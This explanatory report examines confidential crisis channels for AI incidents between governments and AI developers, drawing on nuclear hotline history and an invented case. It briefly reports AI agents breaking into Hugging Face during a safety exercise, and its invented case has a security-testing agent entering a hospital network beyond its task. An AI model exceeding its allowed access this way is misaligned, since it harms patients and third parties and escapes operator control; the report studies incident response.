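# Confidential crisis channels for AI incidents, between governments and between AI developers

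## What is a crisis channel, and why might an AI incident need one?

A crisis channel is a route for urgent, private messages between two parties who have reason to distrust each other. The best-known one links Washington and Moscow. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to build it in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. During the crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev had to rely on ordinary diplomatic channels, and some of their messages arrived many hours late. According to *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020), the first version was a teletype link, and satellite, fax and email came later. Miller lists eighteen agreements that followed elsewhere, from France and the Soviet Union in 1966 to Greece and Turkey in 2020.

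In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, which they were still developing in mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). AI companies have a similar need, because a system that one firm runs can do damage inside another firm's network or in another country.

### Direct lines, back channels and incident channels

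A direct line, or hotline, is a standing communication link between named offices of two governments. Its messages are confidential, but its existence is public, which is useful in itself. By agreeing to the 1963 US-Soviet line, each side showed the other that it took the danger seriously. This made the agreement a confidence-building measure, a step that lowers the risk of misreading without limiting any weapons.

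A back channel is a private line of contact that bypasses the officials who would normally handle the matter, often without their knowledge. Wanis-St. John (2006), in *Back-Channel Negotiation*, contrasts it with the "front channel" of acknowledged diplomacy and compares it to a black market. He gives the example of Henry Kissinger, who as national security adviser hid his initiatives in China, Russia and the Middle East from the American secretary of state. The people who run a back channel have a leader's authority, or acquire it along the way. Participants in unofficial peace talks, which diplomats call Track Two, have no such authority and cannot make commitments on anyone's behalf. Pruitt (2008) defines a back channel as secret communication between the leaderships of opposing groups, and he counts organisations among those groups, so companies can have back channels too.

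An incident channel is an agreed route for telling another government or company about a particular kind of event, with rules on when and how to use it. It can use an existing communication line. The American–Soviet *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971) required each side to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war. According to a Federation of American Scientists summary, they were to use their existing hotline for urgent messages "in situations requiring prompt clarification". In *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, Ruhl (2024) thinks Washington and Beijing could either set up a dedicated line for AI incidents or explicitly agree to discuss them on existing ones.

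These arrangements differ in whether outsiders know the channel exists and in whether messages go through or bypass the officials responsible for the subject.

| | Through the responsible officials | Around them |
|---|---|---|
| **Existence public** | A notification centre that a foreign ministry staffs; most incident channels | The leaders' hotline between Washington and Moscow |
| **Existence secret** | Secret talks that the regular chief negotiator also conducts | Kissinger's contacts behind the State Department's back |

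The leaders' hotline is on the right, although few instruments are more official, because Miller points out that it bypasses the normal policy process by design and that its use can cut most of the government and the military off from information for a time. The lower left cell is a borderline case because Wanis-St. John would still call such talks a back channel, although they bypass nobody responsible.

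For a first warning about an accident, a public channel has the advantage that anyone can look up the number. Kissinger's contacts depended on a handful of people who already knew whom to call. An engineer on a night shift who has just found her company's software inside a foreign network would not be one of them.

The term "AI incident" is harder to define. In *Name it to tame it*, the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies that sets many international policy standards, proposes defining it broadly as any event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. It calls events that could cause harm but have not done so "hazards". The incident definition suits a statistical database, but it is far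 too broad for a crisis line because it includes breaches of intellectual property rights. It also leaves out hazards, even though warnings are most useful before harm occurs. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposes a much narrower definition: a single, distinct event that puts lives or property at risk and calls for a large response at once. Slow problems, such as a model's gradual decline in performance, fall outside it.

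A sensible middle definition for crisis communication is an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction causes or nearly causes serious harm. Governments have not agreed on a definition. VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng* reported that when Washington and Beijing announced their channel, neither explained what would count as an AI incident.

### Four routes for a warning

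One country's leader can contact another's about an AI incident. Leaders have the most authority, since they can order forces to stand down, but they have the least technical knowledge and use this route sparingly. Most incidents will not affect nuclear command and control or infrastructure of similar importance, but Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told the American broadcaster VOA that any that do should quickly reach both leaders.

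Crisis channels can also connect government agencies below the level of national leaders. The model is the pair of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that Washington and Moscow set up in 1987, with staff on duty around the clock. The centers pass on the notifications that arms control treaties require, and they can also send ad hoc messages. According to *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023), the staff test the line with human contact every two hours. Unlike the leaders' hotline, links at this level are meant to settle a mishap before a president has to deal with it.

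Developers can also warn each other. A frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) may discover that its system has entered a competitor's network, or that a flaw in its model probably exists in other firms' models too. A call between developers can be fast, and the people on it understand the technology, but they cannot speak for a state.

The last route runs from developer to government, and the law has begun to require reports that were once voluntary. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) describe two such laws in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. The EU AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents", and California's SB 53 requires reports of "critical safety incidents" involving frontier models. But a report filed in California doesn't help a victim abroad until somebody forwards it. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy,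 told VOA that before the American and Chinese governments can notify each other of anything, each needs a domestic system that makes its own companies report. Notification between governments therefore depends on developers reporting first, and each handover takes time.

### Accident or attack

The affected side can see the effects of an incident but not the intent behind it, and it has to decide quickly how to respond. The American working paper of December 1962 that led to the hotline noted how readily a government mistakes an accident or an unauthorised act for a deliberate one, and warned that in a crisis such "erroneous assessments may dictate a rapid and disproportionate response".

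Time pressure makes the mistake likely. The Quincy Institute's *Preventing and Managing a US-China Crisis*, a manual for American officials current to August 2026, defines a crisis as an event that leaders perceive as threatening a basic interest, that presses them to respond, and that raises the probability of military conflict or of major political and economic damage. Under those conditions a government cannot wait weeks for a forensic report, so it relies on what it already believes about its rival. According to the manual, the American and Chinese governments each tend to see the other as aggressive and duplicitous. Silence from the other side then looks like guilt, but the manual advises against reading it that way, because Chinese leaders who have not answered may not have agreed on an answer yet.

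A message helps because the side that caused the damage knows things the victim cannot learn from its own machines, especially whether anybody ordered the act and how to stop it. Ruhl imagines an American autonomous vessel or aircraft malfunctioning in the South China Sea. The US military would want to tell its Chinese counterpart that nobody intended what the craft was doing. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* reported that proposals drawn up by American and Chinese negotiators before the September 2026 summit included this type of notice, for acts of autonomous systems that the other side could mistake for an attack.

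So far this is the nuclear problem with new hardware. AI adds three complications.

The government on the line may not know what happened. The 1963 hotline joined two governments that owned the weapons in question, but private companies run most frontier AI systems. Gomez and colleagues describe incidents in which the developer sees the triggering event but not the harm, which occurs outside its systems. Karson and Koh concede that both governments have poor visibility into their own industries and that this could itself cause misperception. The danger is that an official denies in good faith that his country was involved, is proved wrong by the logs a day later, and is not believed the next time. Something similar happened over the original hotline in June 1967, when the Soviet premier complained that events had not borne out President Johnson's assurances about operations in Syria by Israeli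 forces, which Johnson did not command.

An AI agent, a system that pursues a task over many steps by using software tools on its own, can also take steps that its operator neither ordered nor foresaw. In 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, according to VOA, citing Reuters. If asked over a hotline whether they were responsible for such an incident, officials might have to give the truthful but awkward answer that their company's system did it, but no person decided that it should.

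An AI incident can happen in more than one country at once, unlike a missile going off by accident. The same model can run on servers in several countries for different customers, so stopping it in one country leaves it running elsewhere. Several governments may see the effects on the same night and suspect different culprits. The government that receives the first warning may have no legal power over most of the machines involved.

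### An invented case: the hospital in State B

VOA asked Kyle Chan of Brookings what an American–Chinese channel would likely cover, and he gave the example of an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The following case builds on that example, and all its details are invented.

A company in State A runs an AI agent that tests a client's network for security flaws overnight. The agent finds a password belonging to one of the client's suppliers that also opens the network of a hospital in State B. At 02:00, State B time, the agent enters the hospital network and continues its task, changing access settings. Patient records and laboratory systems stop working. A second copy of the agent is doing the same job from a data centre in State C. States A and B are rivals, and relations have been bad all month.

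| | One hour (03:00) | Six hours (08:00) | Twenty-four hours (02:00 the next day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hospital in State B** | Systems are down. Staff suspect ransomware and divert ambulances. | An intruder used a supplier's password and worked faster than a person could. No ransom demand has come. | Which machines the intruder changed, but not why. |
| **Government of State B** | Nothing beyond a call to a duty officer. | The traffic comes from State A. Advisers raise the possibility of an attack. | The company's name, but not whether it was working for State A. |
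| **Company in State A** | Nothing. The task appears to be running normally. | The agent has left the client's network. An engineer stops it, without knowing that the other network is a hospital's. | The full record of the agent's actions, which shows that nobody ordered the intrusion. The copy in State C has come to light. |
| **Government of State A** | Nothing. | Nothing, unless the company has called. | State B's accusation and the company's account, which officials have not yet checked. |

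One hour into the incident, no channel would help, because nobody who could send a warning knows there is anything to warn about. By six hours one could, because the explanation exists, but it is split between people in two countries. The engineer knows that the intrusion was a mistake and how she stopped it, and the hospital's staff know what is broken and who is at risk. State B's ministers have only the facts that look like an attack, and if they call their counterparts in State A, they will hear a sincere denial.

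Twenty-four hours after the hospital's systems fail, most of the facts are known to someone, but State B may already have accused State A in public or retaliated. A warning is therefore most useful after the company understands what its agent did and before State B commits to a response, which could be only a few hours. Not all existing lines are that fast. The Defense Telephone Link between the American and Chinese militaries requires 48 hours' notice to set up a call, according to Karson and Koh. A call requested when the hospital's systems failed would connect a full day after the last column of the table.

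### What a channel cannot do

A crisis channel might prevent a second event that State B's government would set in motion because it misunderstood the first. It would not have kept the agent out of the hospital, and it does not help the patients whose ambulances turned away at 03:00. Ruhl treats hotlines as one layer of a defence, used once the earlier, preventive layers have failed.

A channel also does not remove a real conflict of interest. Miller calls the hotline "simply a conduit", and it can carry a threat or a lie as easily as a reassurance. The Quincy Institute's manual acknowledges that all crisis management assumes neither side is deliberately seeking a fight. If State A's intelligence service had sent the agent, its government could use the same line to call the intrusion an accident. Chinese leaders have had a similar suspicion for years. Fortune (2023) reported that they saw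 the hotline as a way for the United States to talk its way out of the consequences of a provocation. The suspicion is not unreasonable, because a state has less reason to be careful if it can easily apologize over a private line.

Karson and Koh try to limit the problem by reserving their proposed channel for shared risks such as malfunction, theft and loss of control. Other mechanisms would handle clearly hostile acts that investigators have traced to a state. This rule is reasonable for the sender, who knows which kind of event it is, but State B's officials at 08:00 do not know and would have to use the channel to find out.

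## When have direct lines between governments worked, and when did they fail?

In October 1962, the American government had to work out what a rival intended, as State B's officials would, and it had no direct line on which to ask. At 9:43 a.m. Washington time on Friday 26 October, a messenger brought the American embassy in Moscow a long letter in which Nikita Khrushchev offered John F. Kennedy a way out of the Cuban missile crisis. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers*, the letter took more than eleven hours to reach the White House. The embassy's telegram, which an online Khrushchev archive reprints as *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962), is marked 7 p.m. Moscow time, a little over two hours after the messenger came, and the White House received it at 9:15 p.m. Washington time. Translation probably took the first two hours, and sending and handling the text took the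 other nine.

Ruhl quotes Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, who remembered handing telegrams to a runner and praying that he would not stop on the way to chat with a girl. On Sunday 28 October, Moscow bypassed the telegraph office and broadcast the message that ended the crisis. The foreign minister, Gromyko (1962), told Dobrynin in *Soviet Foreign Minister Gromyko's Instructions to the USSR Ambassador to the USA* that the answer to Kennedy would come by radio. Kennedy (1962) replied to the broadcast before he had the official text, in *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev*. The fastest link between the two nuclear powers was public radio, which could not carry the private half of the bargain, an American promise to remove missiles from Turkey. Kennedy sent that promise through his brother, according to the National Security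 Archive.

The Americans were also unsure who was speaking for Khrushchev. On the day of the long letter, the head of Soviet intelligence in Washington, who went by the name Alexander Fomin, proposed a similar deal over lunch with an American television reporter. Kennedy's advisers took the proposal and the letter as one coordinated offer, but according to the Council on Foreign Relations, Fomin was acting on his own. Miller adds that at one point the White House had two contradictory letters from Khrushchev and based decisions on guesses about Moscow's intentions. A direct line between the leaders would have shortened the wait and made clear who was speaking for Khrushchev.

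### The link of 1963

Washington proposed a direct line to Moscow in December 1962. Miller says the Americans did not expect Moscow to accept, but it did in April 1963. The two governments signed the memorandum establishing the line in Geneva on 20 June, and Kennedy (1963) called it a first step towards reducing the risk of war "by accident or miscalculation".

The annex to the *Memorandum of Understanding Between the United States of America and the Union* (1963) specifies the equipment for a direct line between Washington and Moscow. Messages travelled by telegraph cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki. The operators at the two ends coordinated their work over a radio circuit through Tangier, which also carried the messages if the cable failed. Each side wrote in its own language, so the United States gave the Soviet Union four sets of teleprinters with Latin type and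 received four Russian sets in return, all with a year's spare parts. Neither side paid for the teleprinters, but the Soviet Union bought its encoding machines from the United States. Each government prepared the coded tapes needed to read its messages and delivered them to the other's embassy in its own capital.

The American hotline terminal was in the Pentagon's command centre, not the Oval Office, and had no voice equipment, according to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* (2020). The designers worried that two leaders on the telephone would depend on a rushed interpreter, and that neither could take back a remark made in anger or translated badly. According to VOA, the hotline was meant to speed up written communication and slow down spoken communication. When each side writes in its own language, the receiving side does the translating, so its experts can examine the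 sender's exact words and argue about a single one, as they did four years later.

The first message on the Washington-Moscow hotline, sent on 30 August 1963, was "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog's back 1234567890", chosen because it used every letter and number key. Operators tested the link every day after that.

The two governments promised only to keep their own ends of the line working continuously and to deliver any message promptly to their own heads of government. Neither had to use the line or reply to a message. In a working paper of December 1962, the United States had argued against listing in advance all the situations in which the leaders might use it. It proposed keeping the line for emergencies, such as a military crisis moving too fast for normal consultation, so that traffic on other matters would not weaken it. The line's value would therefore depend on how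 the leaders chose to use it.

### Six days in June 1967

Nobody used the line for anything of substance for almost four years. Miller points out that it went unused even as tension mounted in the weeks before the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, when a message might have helped. On 5 June, the morning the war began, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used it to write to President Johnson. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* about that day counts twenty messages between them by 10 June, when the fighting ended.

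Operators' time notes in the U.S. State Department's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967* show how fast the link was. On 6 June, the Soviet terminal sent a message at 6:07 p.m. Washington time. The Pentagon received it at 6:10, a translator had a rough reading at 6:12, and Johnson had it at 6:15. He approved his reply at 7:45, the operators sent it at 8:23, and Moscow received it at 8:28. Transmission took five minutes of the two hours and thirteen minutes between Johnson receiving the message and Moscow receiving his reply. People spent nearly all the rest deciding what to write, then typing the reply and getting it sent.

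On the same day, Kosygin took more than eight hours to answer a message Johnson had sent that morning. Johnson had suggested that the Soviets support a United Nations resolution calling for a ceasefire and a withdrawal of forces. Before Kosygin replied, the Soviet delegate in New York agreed to a ceasefire without withdrawal, which was worse for the Arab states Moscow supported. Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador to Moscow, who was in the White House that week, believed Johnson would have accepted the version with withdrawal if the Soviets had taken it up in time. Kosygin could reach Johnson within minutes, but he apparently could not keep up with his own delegate's negotiations. Historians whom Miller cites also argue that the hotline carried messages so quickly during the war that leaders made decisions before reports from slower channels had reached them.

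The most useful exchange came on 8 June. Israeli aircraft and torpedo boats attacked the USS *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, off the Egyptian coast and killed 34 of the crew. The American fleet did not know who was responsible. At 9:39 a.m. Washington time, its commander, Martin, authorised his pilots to use force "including destruction" to protect the ship (*Telegram From the Commander of the Sixth Fleet (Martin)*, 1967). Eight armed attack aircraft with a fighter escort were to fly from two carriers towards Egypt, on the fourth day of a war in which Moscow was backing Egypt. The White House had intelligence that the Soviets were watching the fleet closely, and to Soviet observers on a ship or at a radar screen, the flight would have looked very much like the United States entering the war.

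At 11:17, Johnson sent Kosygin a four-sentence message. He explained that Israeli forces had apparently torpedoed the *Liberty* in error and that American aircraft were on their way solely to investigate, and he asked Kosygin to tell the proper parties. The message reached Moscow seven minutes later, and within the hour Kosygin replied that he had passed it to President Nasser of Egypt. Johnson's adviser Walt Rostow commented that the link existed partly to keep military moves from being misread. In a 1968 memorandum of conversation, Thompson called the exchange "a very successful use of the hot line" that had impressed the Russians.

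The message was not quite true, though, because the aircraft were armed and had permission to fire as well as investigate. It was also out of date, because the fleet had sent the order "Recall all strikes" at 10:40, more than half an hour before the operators began transmitting. A State Department official, Foy Kohler, had already telephoned the Soviet embassy to warn it at 10:15, before Washington knew who the attackers were, and again at 11:00, when it knew. The hotline added the president's authority and a direct route to Kosygin, who would otherwise have waited for his embassy's report.

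Despite its flaws, the message probably worked because it concerned something the Soviets were going to see anyway, and because they then saw the aircraft turn round, which was consistent with it. It also asked very little of Kosygin. A warning about a runaway AI system could meet those conditions if the sender can stop the system and the other side can see that it has stopped.

Israel, which had carried out the attack, had notified the Americans even earlier that morning. About two hours after the attack, Israeli officers called in the American naval attaché in Tel Aviv, told him what had happened and apologised. The American secretary of state, Dean Rusk, was furious with the Israeli ambassador about the attack, but told him that the speed of the notice "may have avoided very serious consequences". The notice went through an attaché whom the Israelis knew how to reach, without a hotline.

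Two days later, as Israeli forces advanced in Syria, Kosygin used the same teleprinters to send a threat. He wrote that unless the fighting stopped within hours, the Soviet Union would take "necessary actions", including military ones, and that these might lead to a clash with the United States and a "grave catastrophe". Thompson checked the Russian text to make sure it included the word "military". Some advisers feared that too polite an answer would look like backing down. Johnson replied calmly, 51 minutes after Kosygin's message went out, with an account of the assurances he had from Israel. At about the same time, he made a threat of his own by turning the Sixth Fleet towards the eastern Mediterranean, where Soviet submarines would be sure to notice and report it.

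Miller concludes that the hotline at that moment intensified the crisis. That conclusion seems a little harsh, since Kosygin could have threatened war through an ambassador, and Johnson would then have had more trouble finding out how seriously he meant it. But the case does show that a direct line is not calming in itself. Henry Kissinger later described a hotline message during the India-Pakistan war of 1971 as a way "to keep up the pressure" on Moscow, and Jimmy Carter claimed to have sent his toughest message as president over the hotline after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

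Even the operators could cause misunderstandings. The American operators asked their counterparts in Moscow how to address Kosygin and took the answer literally, so Johnson's first message opened with "Comrade Kosygin". The Russians wondered whether the president was mocking them. Dobrynin, who was at the Moscow end that day, guessed what had happened, but a less experienced reader might not have.

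### From leaders to duty officers

A hotline between leaders is poorly suited to the many small events that might worry a rival but don't merit a president's attention. The governments addressed this gap in stages. According to FAS's *Hot Line Agreements*, one working group at the arms limitation talks of the early 1970s dealt with nuclear accidents, while another worked on making the hotline more reliable. The governments signed the two resulting agreements on 30 September 1971. The hotline agreement called for replacing the radio circuit with two satellite links, which came into service only in 1978.

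The accidents agreement listed triggers, the conditions under which one side must or may send a warning. The Americans had thought such a list undesirable in 1962. The main trigger was an accidental or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation. Each government also had to give notice of planned launches of missiles that would leave its territory in the other's direction. And each had to notify the other if its missile warning systems detected unidentified objects or signs of interference that could create a risk of war. The side that detected the objects or interference had to report them, whoever had caused them. This gave governments a recognised way to raise an unexplained signal with the other side before deciding what it meant, without making an accusation.

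The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers of 1987 took over routine notices, while the leaders' line still carried urgent messages. The two use similar equipment, according to the Arms Control Association. The practical difference is the endpoint, the office or person at each end who sends, receives and acts on messages. At a centre, the endpoint is a duty officer whose regular job is to exchange messages, using set forms, with a counterpart who expects them. Contact between the centres is routine and lacks the significance that any message on the leaders' hotline carries.

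How often a line is used seems to matter more than the rank of the people using it. American and Russian air commanders opened a line to keep their aircraft apart over Syria, and they used it up to ten or twelve times a day, according to press reports that Miller cites. Relations between the two countries were dreadful at the time, but the officers had a narrow subject to discuss and an immediate interest in avoiding collisions.

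In 2013, the United States and Russia agreed to use the centres' link for cyber incidents as well, a purpose its founders did not have in mind. On 31 October 2016, a week before the American presidential election, the Obama administration used it to warn Russia against interfering with the vote. American officials later told reporters that Russia confirmed receipt the next day but did not reply in substance until after the election, when it sent a denial.

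It is hard to judge whether this exchange succeeded. The link worked, in that the warning arrived and the Americans knew that it had. No large attack on voting systems followed on election day, but nobody outside the Russian government can say whether the message had anything to do with that, and the e-mails had already been stolen and leaked. The centres were built for each government to notify the other of its own missile launches and accidents, where both gain from candour. A government accused of wrongdoing has every reason to deny it, however good the link is.

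### Washington and Beijing

American officials considered offering China a hotline as early as March 1971, but the two countries didn't open one between their leaders until 1998. A defence telephone link followed in 2008. Their militaries also signed an agreement in 1998 to hold regular talks on safety at sea and in the air.

On 1 April 2001, an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American aircraft made an emergency landing on the island with 24 people on board. The American embassy in Beijing telephoned the Chinese foreign ministry and military but got no useful answer for about twelve hours. China held the crew for eleven days, until the United States sent a letter that said "very sorry" twice and that China could present as an apology.

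In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, China cut off several military contacts, including talks between theatre commanders and meetings on maritime safety. *Three Takeaways From the Biden-Xi Meeting* (Huang, Kardon and Sheehan, 2023) quotes a Pentagon complaint that Chinese officials "refused, cancelled, or ignored" a series of senior-level dialogues over the following year. The refusals had been going on for six months when an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina on 4 February 2023 and the defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart. China's defense ministry declined, and explained a few days later that the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

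Presidents Biden and Xi agreed at their November 2023 summit to restore contact, which had also been cut off by a political decision. The maritime talks resumed in April 2024. They have been held twice a year since, most recently in Shanghai during a summit between Xi and Donald Trump, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*, which relays the *South China Morning Post*. The two militaries also concluded a memorandum on crisis communication in 2026. These are all improvements, but another political decision could quickly end any of them.

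The record includes at least one success. Ruhl writes that in 2020 American officials learned that the Chinese military feared a surprise American attack before the presidential election. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, reportedly used the military link to tell his counterpart that no attack was coming and that he would call ahead if one were. China took that call, which offered reassurance, did not require anyone in Beijing to explain or concede anything, and provided information the Chinese side badly wanted.

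### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan have a direct line between their directors of military operations. Since a 2004 agreement, they have also had one between their foreign ministries to prevent nuclear incidents, though Miller mentions that observers describe it as moribund. According to a 2020 review by the Arms Control Association, the two countries' nuclear command authorities had no direct link.

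On the evening of 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired a cruise missile that crossed the border and crashed near the Pakistani town of Mian Channu. The Pakistani military said its radars detected the missile seven minutes before it crashed. The missile carried no warhead and nobody died. India did not call Pakistan, which announced the incident the next day. India acknowledged that the missile was its own only on 11 March, when it expressed regret and blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. It did not explain the two-day delay. In August it dismissed three air force officers for departing from procedure, so its first explanation was at best incomplete.

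This is the closest historical match to the invented hospital case, and it is not encouraging. India knew that the launch was an accident, or could have known very soon, and it had a working line to the right people in Pakistan, a nuclear-armed rival with good reason to wonder what was coming next. Pakistan held back, so India's failure to call did no lasting harm, but India could not have known beforehand that Pakistan would do so. A call in the first half-hour could not have stopped the missile, but it would have reached Pakistani officers while they were working out what had hit them.

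Three years later, India and Pakistan used the line between their military directors to end four days of air and missile strikes. The Pakistani director telephoned his Indian counterpart at 3:35 p.m. Indian time on 10 May 2025, and they agreed to cease all firing and military action from 5 p.m. Each side accused the other of violations that night, but the ceasefire held. Accounts differ on how much credit the line deserves. The Trump administration, whose officials had been talking to both governments, announced the ceasefire and claimed to have brokered it, while India insisted that the two militaries had settled it directly. Both could be partly right. Outside pressure may have persuaded the two governments to seek a ceasefire, but they still needed two officers with authority over their forces to agree on when it would start.

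India and Pakistan did not use their hotline during the 2022 incident, when the caller would have had to begin by admitting incompetence. They used the same line to arrange a ceasefire in 2025, after both governments had decided to stop fighting and had something to gain from saying so quickly. Technology cannot explain the difference.

### Why a government does not pick up

In India's case, the would-be sender stayed silent, whereas in the Chinese cases the receiver did not respond. People have offered three explanations for a receiver's silence, and they lead to different predictions.

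A government may fail to answer a crisis line because the official who hears the phone has no authority to respond. He will stay silent for some hours, perhaps a day, without giving a reason, and will talk once his superiors have agreed on what to say. The EP-3 case fits this fairly well. The Chinese leadership had a dead pilot, a foreign aircraft on its soil and an account of the collision from its own navy, and no duty officer was going to decide the government's position himself. Contact came that same evening, through an official who had a position to give. Kosygin's eight-hour delay on 6 June 1967 looks similar, even though he was the head of his government and was not hostile to the channel.

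A government that withholds contact as leverage behaves differently. It announces the silence, ties it to a grievance, and maintains it until it can get something in return for ending it. The August 2022 suspension fits this description almost exactly. Huang and colleagues describe a long pattern in which Beijing breaks off military contact to show displeasure at American actions elsewhere, then offers to restore it as a "concession". The refused call over the balloon also fits, since the ministry readily reached a decision and gave its reason publicly. North Korea has used its lines with the South in the same way. It stopped answering in February 2016, after Seoul closed a jointly run industrial park, and started again in January 2018, when it wanted talks.

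The remaining explanation is the Chinese suspicion, reported by *Fortune*, that the hotline gives Washington a way to talk itself out of the consequences of a provocation. American ships and aircraft operate close to China's coast. The argument is that they are restrained partly by the danger that an encounter goes wrong and nobody can stop it. A reliable crisis line reduces that danger, which makes the United States more willing to send the next aircraft. China should therefore prefer to leave the danger where it is and ask the Americans to stay away.

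The argument that a hotline would make the United States more willing to send patrols near China is sound, and it helps explain why Beijing has been slow to agree to such lines. China's defence ministry resisted the military telephone link for years before agreeing to it in 2007. The argument is much less useful for explaining why a particular call goes unanswered. The balloon was a Chinese craft over American territory, so no American patrol was at stake. China has also had trouble with lines to other countries. Its navy and air force have had telephone links with South Korea's since 2008, but the Arms Control Association reports that they have been used only a handful of times and never to rehearse a crisis. The line that India and China agreed on in 2010 was held up for years over details. The American EP-3 was also flying off Hainan seven years before the military link existed. The United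 States evidently did not need a hotline to feel able to send it, and its declared policy to "fly, sail, and operate wherever international law allows" does not depend on having one.

So the first two explanations account for most of the silence, in different cases, and in the first few hours a caller cannot tell whether an official is waiting for instructions or the leadership has chosen not to answer yet. The 1963 memorandum imposes no duty to reply, and a limited one would help here. If the duty officer at each end may confirm receipt and say that an answer is coming, without asking permission, the caller at least knows the message arrived and can learn something from any later silence. Moscow did that much in 2016, while withholding everything else. Such a rule would have helped in 2001, but not in February 2023, because a government that wants to be seen refusing will keep refusing.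 Isaac Kardon, who co-wrote the Carnegie commentary, calls it "a heroic assumption, given past practice" that the Chinese military would pick up the phone in a crisis at all. He doubts that talking would be enough even if it did, because the two countries' claims about the surrounding sea and air are incompatible.

### The cases side by side

The publicly known cases are a skewed sample. Neither government has released an official list of when the leaders used the Washington–Moscow line, and reference works disagree on when they first did. The Arms Control Association says the Americans first used it after Kennedy's assassination in 1963, whereas the U.S. State Department calls Kosygin's message of June 1967 the first substantive one. Ruhl points out more broadly that governments classify most crisis messages and that nobody can test what would have happened without the hotline.

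The table probably underrepresents successes, especially recent ones. When a call clears up a misunderstanding, both sides have reason to keep it secret, and Milley's became known only because two journalists reported it in a book. The side whose call is refused has reason to complain, and much of the evidence on Chinese silence comes from American officials with that motive. The open archives on 1967 document a minor success to the minute, while records of anything similar from the past twenty years are probably still classified. The table is therefore better evidence of what tends to go wrong than of how often lines work.

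| Case | Endpoint | Delay | Line used? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cuba, October 1962** | Embassies and foreign ministries | Over eleven hours for Khrushchev's first offer | None existed | Settlement, with the final Soviet answer by public radio |
| **USS *Liberty*, 8 June 1967** | Leaders, through teleprinter operators | Seven minutes to Moscow; reply within the hour | Yes, to explain a military move | Moscow accepted the explanation and told Egypt |
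| **Syria, 10 June 1967** | The same | Four minutes to Washington; reply sent after 51 minutes | Yes, for a threat | Tension rose, then eased as the fighting stopped |
| **EP-3 collision, April 2001** | US embassy to Chinese foreign ministry and military | About twelve hours | Calls went unanswered | Crew home after eleven days |
| **Election warning, October 2016** | Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers | Receipt confirmed next day; answer after the election | Yes, for an accusation | Denial; effect unknown |
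| **War scare, autumn 2020** | Senior American and Chinese officers | Not public | Yes, to reassure | Reportedly calmed Chinese fears of an attack |
| **Indian missile, March 2022** | Directors of military operations; foreign ministries | Two days to a public admission | No | Pakistan held back |
| **Chinese suspension, August 2022** | Commanders and defence officials | Twenty months for the maritime talks | Withdrawn | Restored after a summit |
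| **Balloon, February 2023** | Defence chiefs | No call during the crisis | Requested and refused | No military clash; contact stayed frozen |
| **India–Pakistan ceasefire, May 2025** | Directors of military operations | 85 minutes from call to agreed ceasefire | Yes, to fix terms | Fighting stopped, after violations that night |

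## What do secrecy and bypassing the bureaucracy achieve?

India had a working line to Pakistan in March 2022 but still took two days to admit that the missile was its own. A government that admits a mistake expects consequences, and their severity depends partly on who else finds out. Leaders can limit them by keeping the exchange from the public (secrecy) or from the officials who would normally handle it (bypassing). A channel can have either feature without the other, though people tend to confuse the two. The Washington–Moscow hotline, for example, bypasses those officials but is publicly known.

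### What it costs to back down

Political scientists use the term "audience cost" for the political damage a leader suffers at home for backing down in public. The idea became influential mainly through *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994). The paper models a crisis as a contest of endurance in which each leader chooses, at every moment, whether to attack, back down or escalate. The audience cost of backing down rises the longer the public confrontation lasts.

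A hypothetical example shows how secrecy affects such a leader. Two countries dispute a fishing ground. For one of the leaders, giving it up would be a loss of 4, in arbitrary units. If she gives it up publicly, after telling the country that she never would, the humiliation adds 5. Escalating would bring an expected loss of 7, given the chances of winning, losing and getting people killed.

| | Concede | Escalate | What she does |
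|---|---|---|---|
| **In public** | 4 + 5 = 9 | 7 | Escalates |
| **In private** | 4 | 7 | Concedes |

The fishing ground is worth the same in both rows, so she risks a war in the first row only because people are watching. If her rival faces the same numbers and has also made a speech, neither will back down, although each would have done so in private.

She would take the private deal even at some risk of a leak. If she puts the chance of a leak at *p*, her expected loss from conceding privately is 4 + 5*p*, which is below 7 as long as *p* is under 60 per cent.

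Fearon himself was interested in how the extra 5 points can be useful. A leader who threatens in private and then backs down loses only 4 points, so her rival has little reason to believe the threat. After a public threat, backing down would lose her 9, and she would rather fight. The 5 points that keep her from backing down also make her threat believable, because her rival can work this out. Public confrontation therefore lets each side learn what the other would actually fight for. Fearon suggested that democracies might signal more clearly than dictatorships, because their leaders have more to fear from their audiences.

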